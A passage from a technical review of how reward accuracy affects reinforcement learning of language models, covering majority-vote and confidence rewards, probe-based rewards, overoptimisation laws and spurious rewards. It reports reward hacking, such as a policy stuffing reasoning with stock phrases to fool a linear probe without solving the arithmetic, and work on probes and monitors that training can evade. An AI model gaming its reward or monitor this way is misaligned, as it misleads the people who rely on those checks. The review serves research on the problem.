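The last column shows an alternative predictor that needs no training: how much more often a model solves a problem at least once in 256 attempts than in a single attempt. The rank correlation with the actual gain is 0.99 for the collapse step and 0.85 for this alternative, but seven models are too few to show that the collapse step is reliably better, and all the gains were measured on one benchmark of 30 problems. Faster settings used 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion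 for full training. With those settings, three of the models collapsed between steps 14 and 22, which makes them hard to rank.

The paper says that the step needs no ground-truth labels, which is true of the training because it uses only votes. Measuring reward accuracy still requires the true answers to at least a sample of the prompts, because it compares each reward with the one the true answer would give.

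The vote reward can't replace those labels, because it approached 1 both in the stable run with 32 problems and in runs that collapsed. A developer without labels could check whether the model gives the same final answer to many unrelated problems, since that answer can't be right for all of them. The published results don't show whether this check would predict later gains equally well.

The 1% threshold also marks a very late stage of failure. Reward accuracy can fall that low only if the vote is wrong on at least 99% of prompts and nearly all rollouts agree with it. The paper bases the step's predictive power on the sharpening theorem, but under that theorem votes never change, so a model whose votes were right on more than 1% of prompts at the start would never reach the threshold. The step must therefore reflect votes that change from right to wrong, which the theorem rules out.

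### Does confidence separate correct programs from incorrect ones?

Majority voting is hard to apply to code because two correct programs can look very different. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, tested confidence rewards instead. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems, using self-certainty, token entropy, trajectory entropy or the gap between the two most likely tokens as the reward. A comparison run used GRPO with rewards from tests.

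At step 105, they sampled eight programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench v5, a coding benchmark, and measured how well four confidence scores separated correct programs from incorrect ones. They used the rank-biserial correlation, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1. All four scores separated the programs less well for the policy trained on self-certainty than for the one trained on tests. Confidence had risen for both correct and incorrect programs, and the two groups' scores overlapped more. Policies trained on the other three confidence rewards showed the same pattern.

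A rise in confidence shared by the whole group does no harm by itself, because GRPO cancels it. The overlap in confidence between correct and incorrect answers is harmful because the remaining differences are less closely related to correctness, and normalisation scales them back up to full size. However, the comparison pools all the problems, so some of the lost separation could be between easy and hard problems, and differences between problems don't affect a GRPO update.

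Accuracy rose and then fell, as in mathematics. With token entropy as the reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6% at step 30, above the 15.4% that training on tests reached at step 100. With self-certainty, it fell to 9.3% by step 200. By step 100, responses under the confidence rewards had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, although some longer runs ended with responses close to the length limit instead. Training directly on the benchmark's 279 problems delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

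Jin and colleagues also switched runs from self-certainty to test-based rewards partway through training. A run that switched at step 50 reached 15.1% after 40 more steps, while one that switched at step 105 reached only 12.0%. Token entropy did less lasting damage, and a run that switched from it at step 105 still reached 14.8%.

Qwen3-4B was an exception to this pattern. Training it on self-certainty reached 41.5% on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 34.6% for training on tests, and kept its lead through step 105. The two methods were level on the newer v6 problems. A larger model is not always safer, since Qwen2.5-Coder-7B declined much as the 1.5-billion-parameter model did.

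Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, partly explain such differences. They prove that lower uncertainty about the answer doesn't by itself make the right answer more likely. For example, a policy might give the right answer 40% of the time and two wrong answers 35% and 25% of the time. If it shifts to 20% on the right answer and 80% on one wrong answer, entropy and accuracy both fall by about half. In tests of 16 models, falling entropy during a response was an unreliable sign of progress in base models. It generally became more reliable after further training on reasoning, but could weaken again on problems too hard for the model. This fits the finding in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that fine-tuned models usually last longer than their base versions under majority-vote training.

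### Three measures of self-confirming bias

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the feedback between policy and reward with three numbers. For rollout i, let $r_i$ be the reward used in training, $c_i$ its correctness, and $\tilde r_i$ the score it would get from its own policy's votes or confidence alone.

$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i - c_i|, \qquad \rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i - \tilde r_i|, \qquad \rho_{\text{symbias}} = \frac{\text{FN}}{\text{FP}} - \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

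The first is the average size of the reward's errors. For a majority vote, this equals 1 minus reward accuracy, so it grows as the policy becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

The second measure shows how closely the reward follows the policy's own majority vote. When the reward is an ordinary majority vote, $r_i$ and $\tilde r_i$ are equal, so the measure is always 1. It is informative only when the reward uses another source, such as a second model.

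The third measure compares FN, the average reward withheld from right answers, with FP, the average reward given to wrong ones. It takes the ratio FN/FP and subtracts $p_t/(1-p_t)$, the ratio that would result from random errors affecting right and wrong answers equally. A negative value is meant to indicate too much reward for wrong answers. But on a prompt where the vote is wrong, the measure is $p_t/p_m - p_t/(1-p_t)$, which is never negative. Where the vote is right, there are no errors and the ratio is undefined. A negative value for majority voting must therefore come from pooling prompts or from how the calculation handles prompts without errors, so a report of this measure should explain both.

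Tan and colleagues tested each factor separately by adding artificial errors to true rewards on arithmetic problems. More noise slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. At a fixed noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than withholding reward from right ones, as in the experiments with fixed checkers. Tying the reward more closely to the policy's own answers helped on prompts where the majority answer was right and hurt where it was wrong.

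They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several rewards and averaged the results over six benchmarks:

| Training reward | Accuracy | At least one of eight attempts correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Language-model judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Share of rollouts with the same answer | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
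| Combined votes of two policies | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Rewards from majority voting and self-certainty raised accuracy, but the trained models solved fewer problems within eight attempts than the untrained model, as sharpening would predict. Combining two policies closed most of the gap to rewards based on true answers. Each policy trained on a different part of the data, so one could disagree with the other's confident mistakes. The method also changes how it weights rewards and selects rollouts, so the second policy doesn't account for all of the improvement. Two policies can still make the same mistake, which only outside information can correct. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that providing true labels for well-chosen prompts with wrong votes substantially reduced collapse.

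## Learned scorers that rank well until they become the reward

A learned scorer is trained on labelled answers, unlike a majority vote or a confidence score, and it can rank new answers from the same policy very accurately. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) uses the same scorer first to choose among finished answers and then as the training reward. It is a Stanford course project on a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, but few other papers compare the two uses so directly.

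### A probe that picks good answers

Yeung and Ramaswamy trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, the arithmetic game that Khalifa and colleagues also used. They first trained it for 100 steps with an exact checker as the reward, which raised its accuracy on a small test set from 28.6% to 53.5%. They used RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

At every token, each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one of these lists. Here it estimates the chance that the coming answer is right:

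$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where h is the hidden state at layer 16, taken at the token that ends the model's reasoning. Yeung and Ramaswamy fitted the weights w and the constant b to rollouts that the exact checker had labelled.

On 406 problems left out of the fitting, the probe had an AUROC of 0.980 pooled across problems and 0.927 on average within a problem. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 rollouts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the model answered only where the probe was most confident, about half the time, 98% of its answers were right.

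### The same probe as the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy then did two 100-step RLOO runs with the probe's probability as the only reward. The exact checker still scored the rollouts, but its scores had no effect on the updates. The first run started from the model whose rollouts the probe was trained on, and the second from the earlier model, before any reinforcement learning.

| Step | First run: probe | First run: checker | Second run: probe | Second run: checker |
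| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In the first run, the probe's and the checker's scores diverged after about step 30. The policy gained almost nothing even before that. Over the first 20 steps, the probe's score rose by 0.11 and the checker's by only 0.01.

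The second run went wrong sooner. Probes transferred between the two models kept an AUROC of at least 0.95, so an unfamiliar starting policy isn't an obvious explanation. The covariance rule would predict an initial rise in correctness for such a probe, but any rise ended within 20 steps.

Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the checker's figures as accuracy, but the logged figures seem to include the 0.1 credit the checker gives to a readable wrong answer. In a separate evaluation, the accuracy of the first answer in each response fell from 55.0% to 23.6% in the first run and from 29.0% to 7.3% in the second, so the real losses were probably larger than the table shows.

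### Stock phrases without the arithmetic

To find out what the policy had learned, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted how many of seven kinds of stock phrase (such as "let me", "step by step" and "therefore") appeared in each rollout's reasoning.

| | Model trained on the checker | Model from the second probe run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of kinds, out of 7 | 2.00 | 4.32 |
| Rollouts with at least three kinds | 15.1% | 100% |
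| Wrong rollouts with at least three kinds | 12.5% | 100% |
| Correlation between count and correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Correct rollouts | 60.7% | 7.7% |

In the rollouts used to fit the probe, correct answers tended to contain more of these phrases. A probe could give higher scores for the phrases and still rank those rollouts well. Once the probe became the reward, the policy could raise its score by using the phrases without doing the arithmetic. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, it answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

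This account of the second run is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The two columns compare different models, not the start and end of one run, because the second run began from the model before reinforcement learning. The correlation also could hardly have stayed high when every rollout contained the phrases and few were right. A direct test would be to add the phrases to a fixed set of wrong answers and check whether the probe's score rises.

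The policies in the two runs exploited the probe differently. The first rambled and gave many answers in one response, while the second committed to a single answer early. Both ended with probe scores of about 0.99, so removing the stock phrases from the probe's training data might not have been enough to prevent exploitation.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also argue that training changed what the probe's direction does inside the model. Before probe training, pushing hidden states along w affected accuracy no more than a random push did. After the first run, at one of three strengths, accuracy was 8.3 points higher with a push along w than with a random push. With about 97 test cases, that difference is roughly 1.4 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent, so it could easily be chance.

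### Has anyone repeated the result?

The evidence for the collapse comes from one small model, one task, one algorithm and one run from each starting point. Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated only the scoring tests, not the training, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. There the probe had an AUROC of 0.974, and best-of-16 selection gained 8.6 points. That model almost never gave several answers in one response, so training it against the probe might not lead to the exploit seen in the first run.

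No other team appears to have repeated the full comparison, but several have trained models on probes for other purposes. The closest study is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which used probes to make models less harmful and more honest. When the probe was frozen, training moved the models' hidden states to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but the harmful behaviour remained. Refitting the probe after every model update reduced harmful responses substantially. Each refit used the same labelled responses and recomputed their hidden states with the updated model, so no new labels were needed.

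That method sends gradients directly through the probe, unlike reinforcement learning on a probe's score. Refitting the probe on old responses may also not fix the problem of stock phrases, because those phrases still correlate with correctness in the old responses.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample in *Features as Rewards*. They trained Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct its own false claims, with probes supplying the main part of the reward. After 360 steps, the trained model hallucinated 10% less even without a correction step. The probes chose among 32 attempted corrections as well when reading the trained model as when reading the original, though this test used a single seed.

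Two features of the design may have helped. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy could raise its score only by changing its text, whereas Yeung and Ramaswamy refreshed their copy from the latest checkpoint every round. Prasad and colleagues also multiplied the probe's score by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic. But Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the probes' training data and judged the results, so the evaluation would miss any mistake the probes had learned from its labels.

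*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) likewise found that the training method determines whether a probe stays useful, and that probes refitted after training regain high accuracy. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), which used ten seeds per setting, found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked as part of the reward. A highly accurate probe can therefore collapse when it is used in training, but this does not always happen.

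### A high AUROC can hide one kind of failure

AUROC treats all wrong answers as one class, although a scorer may detect some kinds of failure much better than others. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from robot control, in which a simulated robot must open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Robometer, a learned reward model, takes eight frames of the attempt and outputs a probability of success. The simulator's record of the drawers is the reference check.

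Luo and colleagues separated wrong-object failures, in which the robot opens the upper drawer instead, from other failures, in which it usually achieves little. In one study they scored 20,992 attempts by a starting policy and policies trained from it:

| Failures compared with successes | Number of failures | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All failures | 14,652 | 0.813 |
| Other failures | 11,016 | 0.959 |
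| Wrong-object failures | 3,636 | 0.372 |

The overall figure is an average of the other two, weighted by how common each kind of failure is:

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong object}} + (1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}}.$$

Here λ, the share of failures that involve the wrong object, is about 0.25, so the overall AUROC is 0.25 × 0.372 + 0.75 × 0.959 = 0.81. It is high because three-quarters of the failures are easy to recognise, even though Robometer tends to score opening the wrong drawer above opening the right one. This problem was visible before this training began, when the AUROC against wrong-object failures was 0.365 on the starting policy's 512 attempts.

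Training on Robometer increased those failures. Luo and colleagues tried two starting policies: a "warm start" that had already trained on learned rewards, and one that had learned only from demonstrations.

| | Warm start | Demonstrations only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC against wrong-object failures | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Average score of successes | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Average score of wrong-object failures | 0.70 | 0.61 |
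| Average score of all attempts | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Change in successes | +8.4 points | +10.2 points |
| Change in wrong-object failures | +3.8 points | +10.9 points |
| Change in wrong-object failures when training on true task completion | −1.6 points | +1.6 points |

Training on Robometer produced a wrong-object failure rate 5.3 points higher than training on true completion when starting from the warm start (95% interval ±2.8), and 9.2 points higher when starting from the other policy (±3.8). On a physical robot, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training on Robometer and to 10.0% after training on true completion.

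The success rate also rose, so this isn't reward hacking as defined earlier. A developer who watched only that rate would have seen steady improvement while the robot opened the wrong drawer more and more often.

Splitting AUROC by failure type can reveal such a problem in advance, because a value below 0.5 shows that the reward tends to be higher for that failure than for success. But wrong-object failures increased more for the policy with the better split AUROC, 0.54. The split AUROC compares these failures only with successes, whereas training mostly replaced other failures, which scored far lower. As with the covariance rule, light optimisation makes a class of attempts more common if its average score is above the overall average. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.61, compared with 0.32 overall. In a set of smaller drawer experiments, this gap correlated at 0.80 with the change in wrong-object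 failures, while the split AUROC correlated at 0.10.

Luo and colleagues use the comparison as a check before training. They run the starting policy, label its failures by type, and compare each type's average score with that of the attempts it could replace. The check was right in all nine studies, and in seven they made the prediction in advance. On a task with two cubes, they predicted which of three arrangements would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often. That error rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they named and disappeared in the other two.

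To use the check, someone has to judge which attempts compete. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt. With the cubes, the policy was mainly choosing between two positions, so the right comparison was with successful stacks. Someone also has to think of the failure type. Once Luo and colleagues knew what was wrong, they repaired the reward by putting the other objects back in their original places and scoring the re-rendered scene. Training on that reward no longer increased the failures.

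Splitting the AUROC by type of wrong answer would probably not have given a clear warning about the Countdown probe. About 12.5% of the checker-trained model's wrong answers contained at least three kinds of stock phrase. If the overall AUROC was 0.980, the AUROC against those answers was at least about 0.84. It would be that low only if the probe ranked all the other wrong answers below every correct one. The wrong answers that later came to dominate must have been rare in that sample or unlike anything in it.

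### Overoptimisation before verifiable rewards

Researchers had measured this kind of failure in learned models of human preference before RLVR existed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and used the gold model to score the results. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

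$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}},$$

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain is back to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. So whatever the constants, the policy loses its whole gain by the time the KL divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

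Gao and colleagues found that larger policies gained less from optimisation but peaked at a similar divergence. At a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty could still help by keeping the policy from going past the peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the same formula to methods that train directly on preference data, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. These methods have no separate reward model, so overoptimisation can occur without one. In the drawer experiments, success rose along with the harmful failure, so a curve of average performance would miss the failure.

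The 2022 paper had no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model with normally distributed gold rewards. The gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here σ is the spread of gold rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this limit, and more data raises it only slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 12%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a rule of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

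The theorem assumes that developers choose the comparisons without knowing anything about the gold rewards. It doesn't cover labels they collect during training for the answers the policy has started to give.

### Agreement with an expert during training

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, collected labels of that kind. In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and a second copy of it was the proxy grader. Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model, stood in for a human expert who can judge only a small fraction of the stories. A story has no right answer, so the reference was the expert's score out of 100. In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote research plans and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert.

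The advantage correlation between the proxy and the expert, averaged over prompts, fell during reinforcement learning, and it tended to fall faster for proxies that were easier to exploit. A clean estimate of the correlation required about a thousand expert-graded samples.

The initial correlation helped predict how good the resulting policy would be only among proxies built in the same way. Among grading prompts with written rubrics, those with a higher initial correlation usually led to better policies. Prompts containing a few examples of expert grading could also have a high correlation, but the policy learned to exploit them sooner.

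In later rounds of one rubric run, the correlation was sometimes still positive while the expert's score fell. One possible reason is that correlation doesn't reflect how widely the expert's scores vary on each prompt. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 on a prompt where the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 2, and −0.2 on another where the standard deviation is 10. The average correlation is +0.2. But after normalisation, the expected change in expert score is proportional to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on the first prompt and −0.2 × 10 = −2 on the second, so the total expected change is negative.

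That can't be the whole explanation, because Ye and Benton also estimated the change from the gradients themselves, and this estimate usually predicted improvement even when the expert's score was falling. They suggest that bad changes can be much more sudden than good ones, since a policy that becomes incoherent or far too wordy loses many points at once. An estimate based on small steps would miss such a drop.

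### What fresh labels restored

Ye and Benton periodically updated the proxy with expert feedback on the policy's latest stories. They measured success as a share of the 39 points the policy gained when trained directly on the expert's scores.

| Proxy for Qwen3-8B | Effect of fresh expert feedback | Share of possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original grading prompt | No updates | 8% |
| Rewritten rubrics | Correlation generally stayed below its initial level | Up to 35% |
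| Grader trained on the expert's scores alone | Correlation rose sharply, then fell within a few hundred steps | Not stated |
| Grader trained on the expert's full written feedback | Correlation held up much better | About 80% to 100% |

Relabelling alone therefore did not stop the policy from exploiting the grader. The grader trained only on scores had as many labelled stories as the most successful version of the grader trained on written feedback, yet the policy exploited it within 200 steps of every update. With rubrics, most of the improvement came before the second round. Wang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier work, where repeatedly retraining reward models slowed overoptimisation but helped less each time.

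Full recovery took 20,000 expert-graded stories at the start and 10,000 more in each round. Starting with 3,000 and adding 1,500 per round recovered about 80%. Ye and Benton ran only one or two seeds per method. They also found overoptimisation hard to reverse.

They also restarted training from the original policy with each of the graders from three successive rounds. Near that policy, all three had similar correlations with the expert, so an audit of the starting policy would have rated them about equally. After several hundred steps, the second and third graders agreed with the expert more than the first did. Both recovered the full gain, while the first, trained only on the original policy's stories, did not. The later graders had seen more labels as well as labels from later policies, so the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

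## When high agreement does not help and low agreement does not hurt

Ye and Benton compared graders that had similar correlations with the expert near the original policy but led to policies of different quality. Correlation does not measure how strongly a reward separates the policy's choices, and a reward that agrees less with correctness can sometimes improve a policy faster.

### Correlation times signal strength

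Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, derives an exact formula for this. It applies to success conditioning, which trains a policy to imitate its own accepted answers. Suppose the policy makes a choice a, such as which method to try on a problem. Let q(a) be the probability that the answer then turns out right, and q̃(a) the probability that the reward accepts it. Imitating accepted answers multiplies the probability of a by $\tilde q(a)/\mathbb{E}[\tilde q]$, so accuracy rises by $\text{Cov}(q,\tilde q)/\mathbb{E}[\tilde q]$. A reward equal to correctness would raise it by $\text{Var}(q)/\mathbb{E}[q]$. Dividing one gain by the other gives

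$$\frac{\text{gain from the reward}}{\text{gain from correctness}} = \frac{\sigma_{\tilde q}/\mathbb{E}[\tilde q]}{\sigma_q/\mathbb{E}[q]}\times\text{Corr}(q,\tilde q).$$

The correlation measures alignment. The fraction compares signal strength, which is how much the chance of success varies between choices, relative to its average.

Suppose a policy tries three methods equally often:

| Method | Answers that are right | Answers the reward accepts | Share after imitating right answers | Share after imitating accepted answers |
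| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 33% | 11% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 40% | 67% |

The reward wrongly prefers A to B, and its correlation with correctness across methods is only 0.76. But its signal is 4.4 times as strong as that of correctness, so training on it raises accuracy about 3.3 times as much (0.76 × 4.4). Accuracy rises from 50% to 54.4%, compared with 51.3% for training on correctness. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards instead of their mean, but with large groups and a separate parameter for each method, the gain from the reward would still be about 2.2 times as large at first.

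This can happen because a single right answer is weak evidence about which method is best. For complete answers whose correctness is fixed, no reward can be better than correctness, because one exact step of imitating only the right answers would bring accuracy to 100%.

Perfect correlation doesn't guarantee a useful gain either. In one of Russo's examples, two equally common choices succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%, while always making the better choice would raise it to 50.5%.

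Rewarding only payoffs above a threshold can strengthen the training signal, but it can also make the signal favor the worse options. Another of Russo's examples has 99 volatile options, whose payoffs average 0.5 but are often close to 0 or 1, and one steady option that averages 0.9. An option earns the reward when its payoff exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the steady option earns it about 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, a larger gap than between their average payoffs. At 0.99, the steady option earns it about 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one about 6%, so training on the reward lowers the average payoff.

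### Errors that slow, spare or speed up training

Shang and colleagues, whose result on improbable answers appeared earlier, also classify other reward errors by their effect on policy-gradient training:

| Reward error | Effect on training |
| --- | --- |
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful, because it can cause reward hacking |
| A common bad answer scores above the policy's average but below the best answer | Harmful, because the policy can get stuck on it |
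| An answer other than the best has the wrong score, but one below the policy's average | Usually benign, because the answer doesn't gain probability |
| A very improbable answer has the wrong score | Benign for a limited time |
| A common mediocre answer scores too low | Can be beneficial, because the policy doesn't get stuck on it |

The beneficial case arises because policy-gradient training can favour a common, mediocre answer over a rare, better one. In one of the paper's experiments, the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Suppose the best answer starts at 1%, the mediocre one at 10% and the rest at 89%, so the average reward is −0.80. If each answer has its own parameter, the rate of change (probability times advantage, as before) is 0.10 × 1.6 = 0.16 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018 for the best one, so the policy moves towards the mediocre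 answer about nine times as fast. As the mediocre answer's probability approaches 1, the average reward approaches 0.8, so the best answer's advantage shrinks towards 0.2 while the answer becomes even rarer.

Scoring the mediocre answer at −1 removes the trap, because only the best answer is then above average. Shang and colleagues prove that this can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

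Ranking accuracy can't distinguish these cases. It counts a comparison as wrong whenever a worse answer scores at least as high as the preferred one, regardless of how common either answer is or whether its score is above the policy's average. Shang and colleagues tried a version that doesn't count the error if all the worse answers score below that average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and used a separate reward model to judge the results. The new version usually predicted improvement better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but its rank correlation with improvement was still below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

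Even when answers are simply right or wrong, partial credit for wrong ones can slow training. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if both were met. Both rewards have a within-group AUROC of 1, because a fully correct answer always outscores the rest. But when one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy could learn only that constraint from the partial-credit reward, while it could learn both from the all-or-nothing reward. In some other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

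### Near-perfect alignment and falling accuracy

Credit can also vary within a single answer. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* tests a reward computed by cutting each answer into six segments and sampling several continuations from each cut. A segment earns credit if continuations that start after it succeed more often than those that start before it. Training multiplies this credit by a weight and adds it to the usual GRPO advantage.

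Alignment here is the cosine between two directions in parameter space, one from the dense reward and one from a reference estimate of how to raise accuracy. It equals 1 if the two directions are the same. The comparison excludes any part of the update that could come from making whole answers more or less likely.

The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 32 updates on hard mathematics problems. As a control, they shuffled the credit among the tokens of each answer, which kept the amounts the same but reduced alignment to about zero.

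| Credit added to GRPO | Runs | Change in accuracy, in points | Compared with GRPO alone | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14 | +5.6 | – | – |
| Dense reward, weight 1 | 14 | +5.3 | −0.3 | −1.8 to +1.2 |
| Dense reward, weight 4 | 6 | −4.9 | −10.5 | −14.4 to −6.1 |
| Dense reward, weight 5 | 8 | −7.1 | −12.4 | −16.1 to −8.7 |
| Shuffled credit, weight 4 | 5 | +2.2 | −3.8 | −9.4 to +2.3 |
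| Shuffled credit, weight 5 | 5 | +3.8 | −2.2 | −6.1 to +2.5 |

The well-aligned reward hurt performance more than the shuffled one. At weight 4, where both used the same scaling, its results were 7.4 points worse on the five seeds they shared. Large token-level credits alone therefore don't explain the loss.

A loss of alignment does not explain the fall in accuracy either. The team measured alignment every four updates in two runs at weight 5, using separate continuations for the reward and the reference. Alignment stayed between 0.969 and 1.000 while accuracy on a fixed set of 100 problems fell from 25% to 12%. Response length stayed within 1% of its level in low-weight runs, and malformed answers did not become more common.

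The policy became much less certain. Its entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58, and its KL divergence from the starting model was about 30 times that of the low-weight runs. The study describes its data only as consistent with overoptimisation as an explanation, and the rise in entropy could itself be the cause.

High alignment also doesn't prove that the direction was right, because the reference came from the same kind of continuations as the reward, each limited to 200 tokens. If that method scored a step wrongly, the reward and the reference could share the error.

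In a separate set of experiments with a learning rate one-tenth as high, the dense reward beat ordinary GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. But the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens, and an alignment score doesn't account for token use. With equal token budgets, training with the dense reward therefore completed 50 updates, compared with 584 for GRPO, and finished 14.3 points behind.

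### Random rewards that raised accuracy

The coding models of Rad and colleagues barely improved at a Youden's J of 0, which is the value for a reward based on coin flips. But in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had already found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Incorrect labels raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding only the format raised it by 13.8.

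They attribute the gains to clipping, which limits how far GRPO can move a token's probability using one batch of rollouts. With a limit of 20%, training stops pushing up a token that starts at a probability of 0.02 once it reaches 0.024. A token at 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so it never reaches the limit. Clipping can therefore favour habits the model already has, even when the rewards are random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that this bias explains the gains. It argues that more accurate models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

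Memorisation is another possible explanation, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably already been trained on many MATH-500 problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that correct rewards produced lasting gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, but random and inverted rewards did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains from such spurious rewards on familiar benchmarks to middle layers that retrieve memorised answers and later layers that adapt to them.

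Some of the gain may also reflect a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers with official or standardised evaluations and found discrepancies, including one in *Spurious Rewards*.

### Why the model and task matter

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, trained two models with six kinds of reward. Their tests included Operation, a set of puzzles with newly defined rules, and SynLogic, a set of harder logic puzzles. The table shows changes in percentage points.

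| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B, Operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | +30.2 | +55.2 | +41.1 | +6.1 | +15.6 |
| Random | +16.7 | +26.4 | +8.7 | −5.7 | +8.8 |
| Incorrect | +16.2 | +33.6 | −1.5 | −6.1 | +9.6 |
| Format only | +14.5 | +10.0 | 0 | −1.0 | +8.4 |
| Majority vote | +28.6 | +29.2 | +1.3 | +5.2 | +6.8 |
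| Low entropy | +30.0 | +40.0 | 0 | +5.8 | +13.2 |
| Accuracy before training | 40.8% | 27.2% | 1.5% | 32.5% | 60.4% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that poor rewards help when a model can already solve many of a task's problems within several attempts. They call this "model-task alignment", and it does not depend on whether the reward is accurate. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the gains on Operation. Given the first 80% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 40.2% of MATH-500 problems but for none of the Operation problems.

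The rule has exceptions. Random rewards raised Qwen's SynLogic score by 8.7 points, although the task counts as unfamiliar. Incorrect rewards lowered Qwen's score by 4.4 points on a different puzzle set, which counts as familiar. The figures have no confidence intervals, so some of these differences may be noise.

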